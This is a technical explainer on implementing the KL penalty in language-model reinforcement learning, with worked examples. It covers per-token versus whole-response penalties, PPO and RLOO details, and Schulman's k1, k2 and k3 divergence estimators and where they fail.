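# Implementing the KL penalty in language-model reinforcement learning: reward terms, loss terms and estimators

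## What the KL penalty is and why it must be estimated

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses to prompts, a reward function scores each response, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better, or from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Many training recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began.

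In the vocabulary of the field, the model in training is the policy, π, and the fixed copy is the reference policy, ref. With x for a prompt, y for a response and R for the reward, the objective is

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π, ref)

E is the average over prompts and the responses the policy generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models on this objective in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it in the same form.

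A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and an optimiser that maximises its score alone can end up with responses that score well because of the reward model's errors. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, describes this as the penalty's statistical role.

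Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward over-optimisation using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against the smaller ones. Over-optimisation appeared as a fall in the gold score, after an initial rise, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. At a given divergence from the starting policy, runs with a KL penalty scored higher on the smaller reward model but showed no measurable gain in gold score, so the penalty acted much like stopping the run early. This result comes from a single experimental set-up, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, but it is a reason to credit the penalty with limiting divergence and little more.

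Not everyone uses the KL penalty. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that many training codes for reasoning models, where a program verifies the answers, turn it off. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance with β = 0. When β is above zero, the training code needs a value for KL(π, ref), which is difficult to obtain.

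### Two directions of divergence

The divergence is not symmetric, so its two directions have separate names:

reverse KL: KL(π, ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ref(y)]

forward KL: KL(ref, π) = Σ ref(y) log [ref(y) / π(y)]

The sums run over all possible responses, and the logarithms are natural. Reverse KL is an average over samples from the policy, while forward KL is an average over samples from the reference. Both are nonnegative and equal zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective above contains the reverse KL.

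A very small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Then

reverse KL = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

forward KL = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223

These values are close, as they tend to be when the policy has not moved far. If training moves the policy further, to 0.99 and 0.01, reverse KL is 0.637 and forward KL is 1.614. As the probability of B approaches zero, reverse KL levels off at log 2, or 0.693, while forward KL grows without limit. A policy under a reverse KL penalty can therefore drop an answer altogether and incur only a bounded penalty. The penalty is much larger for putting probability on responses that are very rare under the reference, which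 are likely to include the strange text that exploits a reward model's errors.

The literature uses "reverse KL" inconsistently. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(ref, π), whereas *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses it for KL(π, ref), as above.

### From whole responses to tokens

A real response is a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. The probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far (the prefix). Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

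log π(y) − log ref(y) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ | prefix) − log ref(yₜ | prefix)]

Each bracket on the right is the log-ratio of one token. Now average both sides over the policy's responses. The left side becomes the divergence between distributions over whole responses, the sequence KL. On the right, hold a prefix fixed and average over the next token, and the bracket becomes the divergence between two next-token distributions, the token KL. The result, which Tang and Munos use as their starting point for sequences, is

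sequence KL = E[ Σₜ token KL at position t ]

with the prefixes coming from the policy's own responses.

The sequence KL weights the divergence after each prefix by the probability that the policy generates that prefix. We can show this by extending the example by one token, where the policy chooses A first with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After A, the policy and the reference have identical distributions for the second token. After B, the policy again assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference assigns 0.5 and 0.5. The sequence KL is 0.193 for the first token, plus 0.8 × 0 for the branch after A, plus 0.2 × 0.193 for the branch after B, which comes to 0.231.

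With two tokens, this sum is easy to do by hand. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in their simplest tasks, continuations of 24 tokens, which is a sentence or two. That allows 50,257²⁴, or about 7 × 10¹¹², different responses. If responses can have any length, the sum has infinitely many terms, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025).

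The KL at a single token position can be computed exactly, because it has one term per vocabulary entry and both models already produce all of those probabilities to predict the token. Amini and colleagues build an estimator on this exact sum. The KL over whole responses also requires an average over prefixes, which are too numerous to enumerate, so any practical method has to sample responses from the policy and average over the sample. Common practice is cruder and uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy generated.

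In the two-answer example, the log-ratio is 0.470 if the policy generates A and −0.916 if it generates B. The divergence is the average of these values weighted by the policy's probabilities, 0.8 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.916) = 0.193. The log-ratio of a single sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the divergence, meaning that it is correct on average. In this example, neither possible estimate equals the divergence, and the estimate is negative 20% of the time even though a KL divergence is never negative.

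### The policy gradient and the score

A value for the penalty is not enough. The optimiser needs gradients, meaning the rate at which the objective changes as each parameter changes. The reward already poses this problem, since neither the sampling of a response nor, in general, the reward function has a derivative that the training code can follow. The standard way round is the policy gradient. Leaving out the prompt, and writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters,

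∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

The middle step uses the identity ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). This turns a sum over all responses back into an average over the policy's samples, which the code can estimate. The factor ∇log π(y) is called the score of the response. It points in the direction that makes y more probable, and for a string of tokens it is the sum of the tokens' scores.

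The score has a mean of zero under the policy, and the proof takes one line:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

One consequence is that the code can subtract any constant from the reward without changing the average gradient. This constant is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient from sample to sample.

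To show this in the example, we give the policy one parameter θ, the logit of A, so that π(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). A probability of 0.8 corresponds to θ = log 4 ≈ 1.386. The score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reference ref | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-ratio | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| Score (derivative of log π with respect to θ) | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The mean score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0, as it should be. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The gradient of the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16, but a single sample contributes either 0.2 or 0. With a baseline of 0.2, A contributes 0.8 × 0.2 and B contributes (−0.2) × (−0.8). Both equal 0.16, so the estimate has no noise. The mean reward, 0.8, is a more common baseline, but it works badly in this example because A contributes 0.04 and B contributes 0.64, although the average is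 still 0.16.

The gradient of the reverse KL follows from the same rules, with one complication. The policy appears twice in the formula, once as the weights of the average and once inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇KL(π, ref) = Σ ∇π(y) log [π(y) / ref(y)] + Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

The last sum is the mean score, which is zero. What remains is the average of log-ratio times score:

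∇KL(π, ref) = E[ (log π(y) − log ref(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

For the example this is 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.075 + 0.147 = 0.222. Tang and Munos use the same formula, summed exactly, as their gold standard when the set of outcomes is small enough. Direct differentiation gives the same value. With an even reference, the derivative of reverse KL is π(A) × π(B) × θ, which is 0.16 × 1.386 = 0.222. The gradient is positive, so a step that lowers the penalty lowers θ and moves the policy back towards 0.5.

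The reward and the penalty push the policy in opposite directions and balance when 0.16 = β × 0.222, which gives β = 0.721. This agrees with the general result that the policy maximising the regularised objective is proportional to ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β). At β = 0.721, the exponential factor is 4 for A and 1 for B, so equal reference probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2 after normalisation. A smaller β would move the policy further towards A.

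### Samples from an older policy

Everything so far assumes on-policy sampling, in which the samples come from the current policy. Sampling from any other distribution is off-policy. In practice, the on-policy assumption holds only roughly. Generating responses is slow, so training code often takes several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. Large systems also generate and train at the same time on separate machines, so the copy that generates responses lags behind the one being trained. Even with identical parameters, generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities.

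The remedy is to weight each sample by its importance ratio, which is the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. In the example, suppose the batch was generated at the start of training, when the policy still equalled the reference and gave A and B probability 0.5 each. A plain average of the current log-ratios over that batch tends to 0.5 × 0.470 + 0.5 × (−0.916) = −0.223, which can't be a KL divergence because it is negative. The importance ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. With these weights, the average tends to 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.470 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.916) = 0.193, which is the reverse KL.

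### Which estimator, and where to put it

Someone writing the training code has two decisions to make about the penalty. The first is which estimator to use. The log-ratio is the obvious candidate, but it is noisy. John Schulman presented two alternatives alongside it in 2020, and the three have since been known as k1, k2 and k3.

The other decision is whether to put the estimate in the reward or in the loss, which the optimiser minimises. In the reward, the estimate is treated as a constant, and β times its value is subtracted from R. The policy gradient then multiplies it by the score, like any other part of the reward. In the loss, β times the estimate is added, and automatic differentiation differentiates the estimator's formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step, so this derivative omits the parameters' effect on which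 responses the policy generates. The same estimate, such as 0.470 for a sampled A, can therefore produce a different update in the loss than in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues put the log-ratio in the reward, and this remained the usual choice for language models until 2024, when DeepSeek's GRPO training algorithm moved the penalty into the loss.

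## The penalty as a per-token reward, 2019 to 2022

Three papers by OpenAI researchers set the pattern for putting the penalty in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. All three papers use the same total reward for a response:

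total reward = R(x, y) − β log [π(y) / ref(y)]

Here R(x, y) is the reward model's output. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the code can divide the penalty among the tokens. Ouyang and colleagues describe their penalty as per-token, although their formula covers the whole response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, spell out the layout. Every token receives its own share of the penalty, and the end-of-text token that closes the response also receives R:

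reward of token t = −β [log π(yₜ | prefix) − log ref(yₜ | prefix)], plus R(x, y) if t is the last token

The penalty keeps the policy close to the text that the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also acts as an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The bonus is the term −β log π in the formula, which rewards the policy more for tokens to which it gives a low probability and so discourages it from settling on a few responses. In their story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, because their human judges assessed only style.

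The settings differed between the papers:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 for news articles, 0.03 for Reddit posts, adjusted during training for stories | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Scale of R | mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's samples | mean 0 on human-written summaries | mean 0 on human-written demonstrations |
| Discount factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |

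### One training step

All three teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that takes several gradient steps on each batch and limits how far those steps can move the policy.

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. InstructGPT's batches held 512 responses.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its response and outputs a single number, R.
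3. The policy and the reference each compute the log-probability of every token in the response. The code subtracts one from the other and stores the log-ratios as plain numbers.
4. The code multiplies each log-ratio by −β and adds R to the last token's reward.
5. A value function, which is another network, predicts from each prefix the sum of the rewards still to come. That sum is the return. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token is the return from that token onward minus the prediction.
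6. The optimiser updates the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. It also trains the value function to predict the returns better.

In the last step, PPO multiplies each advantage by the token's importance ratio and, separately, by a copy of that ratio clipped to a fixed range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in InstructGPT. It then maximises the smaller of the two products. The advantage already contains the penalty, so the ratio and the clipping apply to both R and the penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out that a penalty in the reward automatically gets this correction for older samples.

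In this example, a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, with β = 0.1 and R = 1. The value predictions in this table are invented.

| Token | Log-ratio | Token reward | Return | Value prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The return from the first token is −0.04 + 0.01 + 0.97 = 0.94, which is also the total reward of the response. The return from the second token is 0.01 + 0.97 = 0.98. It leaves out the first token's penalty, which the choice of the second token cannot change.

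The second token correctly receives a positive reward of 0.01 from the penalty. Its log-ratio is negative because the policy gives it a probability about 10% lower than the reference does. Rewarding the token raises its probability and so moves the policy back towards the reference. After any prefix, the mean log-ratio over tokens sampled from the policy is the token KL, which is never negative, so on average the bonuses can at most cancel the penalties. A KL estimate from a small batch can still be negative.

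### Why the code holds the penalty constant

The log-ratio depends on the policy's parameters, so automatic differentiation could differentiate through it. The code prevents this by storing the log-ratios as plain numbers or by applying an operation that deep-learning libraries call detach or stop-gradient. The stored log-ratio times the score still gives the gradient of the reverse KL on average, because the other term in section 1's derivation has a mean of zero.

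The effect of forgetting to detach the penalty depends on how the code writes the policy gradient. PPO differentiates the importance ratio times the advantage. At the first update the ratio is 1, and an undetached penalty adds −β times the scores of the current and later tokens. These average to zero, so the mistake adds only noise. Simpler code differentiates the advantage times log π. There, an undetached penalty adds −β log π(y) times the score, which on average is the gradient of an extra entropy bonus with weight β.

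In the two-answer example, the mean of log π times the score is

0.8 × (−0.223) × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.609) × (−0.8) = 0.222

This equals the gradient of the reverse KL, because with an even reference the KL is log 2 minus the entropy. The mistake would double the penalty's gradient from 0.222 to 0.444. With an uneven reference, the extra term would pull the policy towards an even distribution rather than the reference.

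### Why the gradient is exact

Later papers call the log-ratio k1, so PPO's arrangement is k1 in reward. Liu and colleagues note that the InstructGPT paper adopted this arrangement without formally justifying it. They supply a proof that treats the whole response as one action, similar to the derivation in section 1. *A Comedy of Estimators* gives the same result with the log-ratio written as a sum over tokens. Both versions multiply the log-ratio of the entire response by the score of the entire response. PPO multiplies each token's score only by the log-ratios from that token onward, so justifying it takes one more step.

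Write ℓₖ for the log-ratio of token k and sₜ for the score of token t. The response's log-ratio is the sum of the ℓₖ, its score is the sum of the sₜ, and their product contains every pair ℓₖsₜ. Consider a pair in which k comes before t. Once the prefix before token t is fixed, ℓₖ is a fixed number, and the mean of sₜ over the possible next tokens is zero. Hence

E[ℓₖ sₜ] = E[ ℓₖ × E[sₜ | prefix] ] = E[ℓₖ × 0] = 0 for k < t

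These pairs drop out, and what remains is

∇KL(π, ref) = E[ Σₜ sₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ]

where T is the last token. Multiplied by −β, the bracket is the penalty's part of the return from token t. PPO's per-token rewards therefore give the exact gradient of the sequence KL on average. The same argument allows the code to subtract a value prediction, since the prediction depends only on the prefix. The proof assumes on-policy samples, a discount factor of 1 and full returns. It covers the first update on a fresh batch but not the later ones, when the stored log-ratios already belong to a slightly older policy.

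The log-ratios of later tokens make a real difference to this gradient. Recall the two-token example, in which the policy and the reference agree after A but have a token KL of 0.193 after B. Let the parameter θ control only the first token. If the policy generates A first, the log-ratios from there on average 0.470. If it generates B first, they average −0.916 + 0.193 = −0.723. The gradient is

0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.723) × (−0.8) = 0.191

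Direct differentiation gives the same result. The first token contributes 0.222, as before. Raising θ also lowers the probability of B at a rate of 0.16, and each B adds a later divergence of 0.193, so the total is 0.222 − 0.16 × 0.193 = 0.191. The penalty still pulls the policy back towards B, but less strongly, because B leads to a further penalty.

### One penalty for the whole response

The pairs that drop out of the proof have a mean of zero, so keeping them doesn't change the result on average. A simpler design can therefore add up the log-ratios, subtract β times the sum from R, and give the result to every token. In the three-token example, all three tokens receive 0.94.

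Ahmadian and colleagues argue for this design in language-model training. The reward model judges only complete responses, and generating a token has no random effect on the surroundings, since it simply extends the text. They see no need to treat each token as a separate action. Their preferred method is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), where REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient without PPO's clipping. RLOO generates k responses to the same prompt and uses the other responses as the baseline for each one:

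advantage of response i = total reward of i − mean total reward of the other k − 1

If three other responses to the prompt have total rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the baseline is their mean, 0.5, and each token of the example response gets an advantage of 0.44. The gradient stays unbiased because the baseline does not depend on the response it is compared with, and the method needs no value function.

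The drawback is some extra noise, because the second token's update now includes the first token's penalty of 0.04, which the second token could not affect. That is small compared with an R of 1, but a long response has many such pairs of tokens, and the penalties grow with β.

Experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that losing token-level detail does little harm. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred Reddit summaries from RLOO with four samples per prompt to human-written ones 77.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% for PPO. But the methods differ in much more than the penalty, including the number of samples and the source of the baseline. PPO may also have been a weak competitor, since its responses in dialogue training with Llama-7B averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO.

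The same paper makes a closer comparison between REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, which treats the response as one action, and a policy gradient with per-token returns and a learned baseline. Their win rates were, respectively, 70.7% and 70.4% on the summaries, 37.9% and 36.4% on dialogue with Pythia-6.9B, and 55.3% and 52.3% on dialogue with Llama-7B. These results give no sign that dividing the penalty across tokens helps, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of doing so because the baselines also differ.

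### What changes the effective weight

β fixes the balance between R and the penalty only if the rest of the training code leaves that balance alone. Several standard components of reinforcement learning can disturb it.

A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward k tokens ahead by γᵏ. Discounting is common in other applications of reinforcement learning, where it favours rewards that come soon. In language-model training, R arrives at the end of the response, while each token's own penalty arrives immediately. With γ = 0.99, a token 500 places before the last one receives R with a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, but its own penalty with a weight of 1, so the penalty counts about 150 times as much relative to R as β specifies. This distortion disappears near the end of the response, so no single change to β can correct it for every token. Discounting also shrinks the later log-ratios,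 so the gradient is no longer that of the sequence KL. None of the three OpenAI papers used discounting, and Lambert describes γ = 1 as normal practice because the whole response is being optimised.

A learned value function can have a similar effect. PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which mixes observed rewards with predictions. It starts from the one-step errors

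δₜ = rₜ + V(prefix after token t) − V(prefix before token t)

where rₜ is the token's reward and V is the value prediction, which counts as zero after the last token. With γ = 1, the advantage is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ and so on, for a constant λ between 0 and 1. In the three-token example the errors are 0.06, 0.21 and 0.07. With λ = 1 they add up to the first token's advantage of 0.34 in the table, and with λ = 0.95 they give 0.323.

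An observed reward k tokens ahead counts with weight λᵏ, and the value function's predictions make up the rest. If those predictions are accurate, λ doesn't change the average gradient. If they were all zero, λ would act exactly like a discount factor and favour the nearby penalty over the distant R. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so R directly reaches the first token of a 48-token summary with a weight of only 0.09, and much depends on the value function. They initialized it from the reward model's parameters, as Ouyang and colleagues did later, so it could predict R reasonably well from the start. It had to learn to predict the penalties during training, but these are zero at first because the policy and the reference are the same.

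Ahmadian and colleagues found that the reward fell steadily across PPO runs with Llama-7B as they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They attribute this to bias in the value function in general. One form this bias can take is too little weight on R compared with nearby penalties.

The effect of β depends on the scale of R, so normalising the reward changes how strongly the penalty constrains the policy. If the code divides R by its standard deviation σ and then subtracts the penalty, the optimal policy is the one for the original R with a coefficient of βσ. In the two-answer example, A earns 1, B earns 0 and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, so the mean reward and σ are both 0.5. Normalisation turns the rewards into 1 and −1. With β still at 0.721, the optimal probability of A rises from 0.8 to 0.94, and β would have to double to restore 0.8. Subtracting a constant from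 R, as in the 2020 and 2022 papers, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled R, so their β of 0.03 for Reddit summaries is not directly comparable with the 0.05 of Stiennon and colleagues.

The order of operations decides the outcome. If the code rescales the rewards after subtracting the penalty, R and the penalty change together and their ratio survives. A technical note, *ppo norm* (2023), describes a step of this kind called reward whitening, which the training library TRL applied to token rewards in version 0.8.3. It gives the token rewards in a batch a standard deviation of 1 and keeps their mean. For a batch with mean m and standard deviation s, each reward r becomes

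(r − m)/s + m = r/s + m(1 − 1/s)

Whitening divides R and the penalty by the same s, but it also adds the same constant to every token's reward. This constant gives the policy an incentive, unrelated to the reference, to make its responses longer or shorter.

Even with all of these details fixed, β is an awkward way to control the divergence. Stiennon and colleagues list three runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the same starting point and reward model. The KL from the starting model reached 3.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with β = 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19.0 with 0.05, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five. In theory, if R has a normal distribution with variance σ² under the reference, the optimal policy's divergence is σ²/(2β²), so halving β should multiply it by four.

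Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they set a target KL and let β vary. At each step, the code computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clipped it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error. A divergence 50% above the target therefore raised β by 2% per step. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

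## Schulman's three estimators of the divergence, 2020

Ziegler and colleagues had to measure the KL at every step because they let β vary. Engineers who keep β fixed often log the KL too, to see how far the policy has moved. Schulman's short blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) compares three ways to estimate it from samples. Schulman assumed that the code can compute the probability of any one sample under both distributions but cannot sum over all possible samples. The sum may be too large to compute, or it may be easier to store one log-probability per sample than a whole distribution. Schulman thought the second reason was reasonable when the KL is only a diagnostic.

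For a response y sampled from the policy, let r = ref(y)/π(y). The three estimators are

k1 = −log r = log π(y) − log ref(y)

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

In the two-answer example, with a policy of 0.8 and 0.2 and an even reference, they take these values:

| | A (probability 0.8) | B (probability 0.2) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
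| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

The reverse KL is 0.193, so k1 and k3 are correct on average and k2 is 11% too low.

k1 is a noisy estimator because its values have both signs and mostly cancel. It is negative whenever the reference gives the sample a higher probability than the policy does, which happens for about half the samples when the two distributions are close. The problem gets worse as the distributions get closer, because the typical size of k1 shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, while the KL shrinks with the square of that distance. If the policy is 0.55 and 0.45, k1 is 0.095 for A and −0.105 for B. Its mean is 0.005 and its standard deviation is 0.10, twenty times as large.

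### How k2 and k3 reduce the noise

Squaring the log-ratio removes the sign, so every sample counts as evidence that the distributions differ. It is less obvious why half the square should be close to the KL. The explanation starts from the fact that r has a mean of exactly 1 under the policy:

E[r] = Σ π(y) × ref(y)/π(y) = Σ ref(y) = 1

Write ℓ for the log-ratio, so that r = e^−ℓ, and expand the exponential:

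1 = E[e^−ℓ] = 1 − E[ℓ] + E[ℓ²]/2 − E[ℓ³]/6 + …

E[ℓ] is the reverse KL and E[ℓ²]/2 is the mean of k2, so

KL(π, ref) = E[k2] − E[ℓ³]/6 + …

When the policy is close to the reference, ℓ is small and its cube is negligible. With the 0.55 policy, k2 is 0.25% too low on average. The error grows to 11% at 0.8 and to 52% at 0.99. In other cases k2 can be too high on average, since the mean of ℓ³ may be positive or negative.

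Schulman's more general argument uses f-divergences, which are averages of f(r) for some convex function f. When two distributions are close, every smooth f-divergence is approximately the same quadratic measure of distance multiplied by f″(1). The KL comes from f(r) = −log r and k2 from f(r) = ½(log r)², and both have f″(1) = 1. The function ½(log r)² is convex only for r below e (about 2.7), but the argument depends only on its shape near r = 1.

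To get rid of the bias while keeping the noise low, Schulman turned to a control variate. This is a quantity with a known mean that rises and falls with the error of an estimate, so the right multiple of it cancels some of the noise. He used r − 1, which has a mean of zero. In the example, k1 is too high for A, where r − 1 is −0.375, and too low for B, where r − 1 is 1.5. Adding a multiple of r − 1 therefore moves both values towards the KL, and

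k1 + λ(r − 1)

is unbiased for every λ.

The λ that gives the least noise depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman set λ = 1, which gives k3. This estimate is never negative because it is the vertical gap between the line r − 1 and the curve log r, and the line touches the curve at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. In the two-answer example, λ = 1 overcorrects slightly. With λ = 0.739, both answers would give 0.193 and there would be no noise, but this exact cancellation is possible only because there are just two answers.

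The same construction can estimate the forward KL from the policy's samples, with the formula r log r − (r − 1). In the example this is 0.081 for A and 0.791 for B, and the mean under the policy is 0.223, which equals the forward KL. Nielsen and Hadjeres had already used the k3 formula in 2018, with the two distributions interchanged, to estimate an extended form of the KL, as Amos (2026) points out in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*.

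### Tests of accuracy

Schulman tried the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, using ten million samples. The means were 0.1 apart in one test and 1 apart in the other, which gives KLs of 0.005 and 0.5 respectively. The table shows his results as multiples of the true KL.

| | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
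|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the distributions are close, k1 needs 40,000 samples to bring the standard error down to 10% of the true KL, while k3 needs about 200. In the second test, where the true KL is 0.5, k1 is only slightly noisier than k3, and k2 is 25% too high. Schulman observed that k3 had no bias and even less noise than k2 in this test, and wrote that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

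k3 does less well in the two-answer example, where its standard deviation is 0.20 and k2's is 0.12. With a single sample, the typical error (root mean square, including bias) is 0.125 for k2 and 0.195 for k3. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise but not k2's bias, so k2 becomes less accurate than k3 at about 55 samples and less accurate than k1 at about 700.

Tang and Munos found this pattern in a test with 100 options. They drew the reference's logits from a standard normal distribution and added a second random draw to obtain the policy's logits. They measured the squared error of each estimator at different sample sizes, averaged over 100 simulations. With few samples, k2 and k3 were both more accurate than k1. With many samples, the error of k2 levelled off because of its bias, and k1 became more accurate than k2. Overall, k3 had a lower error than k1. Logits drawn in this way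 give a KL of roughly 0.5, so the test covers about the same range as Schulman's.

### Where k3 fails

Neither test used distributions far enough apart to show k3 at its worst. In the two-answer example, if training has moved the policy's probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.637.

| | A (probability 0.99) | B (probability 0.01) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.683 | −3.912 | 0.637 | 0.21 |
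| k2 | 0.233 | 7.652 | 0.307 | 0.54 |
| k3 | 0.188 | 45.088 | 0.637 | 20 |

k3 is still unbiased, but 0.451 of its mean of 0.637 comes from an answer that the policy gives once in a hundred samples. A batch of ten samples contains no B about 90% of the time. The average of k3 is then 0.188, less than a third of the true KL. If the batch contains one B, the average is 4.68, or seven times the true KL.

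The cause is the control variate. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between k1 and r − 1 is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. The variance of r − 1 is another measure of distance, the chi-square divergence:

χ² = E[(r − 1)²] = Σ ref(y)²/π(y) − 1

Liu and colleagues identify it as the source of k3's instability. Putting the two results together gives

variance of k3 = variance of k1 + χ² − 2 [KL(π, ref) + KL(ref, π)]

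The control variate therefore helps only if χ² is less than twice the sum of the two KL divergences. When the distributions nearly coincide, each KL is about half of χ², so the condition holds easily and λ = 1 is close to the best choice. In the example with a policy of 0.8, χ² is 0.56 and twice the sum is 0.83. The control variate stops helping when the policy gives A a probability of about 0.9. At 0.99, χ² is 24.3 and twice the sum is 4.5, and the best λ would be 0.09 rather than 1.

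In Schulman's tests, χ² is e^(μ²) − 1, where μ is the distance between the means. k3 becomes noisier than k1 once μ exceeds 1.12. His second test used μ = 1, just below that threshold, so k3 was still less noisy. At μ = 2, k1's standard deviation would equal the true KL, and k3's would be 3.5 times as large.

For some distributions, k3 has infinite variance. Liu and colleagues show that for normal distributions this happens when the policy's variance is at most half the reference's. They demonstrated it with a reference of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a policy of mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. The true KL is 1.134, and each run used 10,000 samples. Since k3 − k1 = r − 1, their published estimates also give the average r in each run, which should be 1.

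| Run | Mean of k1 | Mean of k3 | Standard deviation of k3 | Mean of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.127 | 0.814 | 8.8 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.134 | 0.682 | 4.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.135 | 0.660 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.126 | 0.977 | 26.7 | 0.85 |

The mean of k3 was too low in every run because the samples included too few of the rare, very large values of r. The third run is the most misleading. Its standard deviation is the smallest, which implies a standard error of 0.015, but its mean is 0.47 below the true KL. The mean of r is a better warning sign than the standard error, and the code has already computed r.

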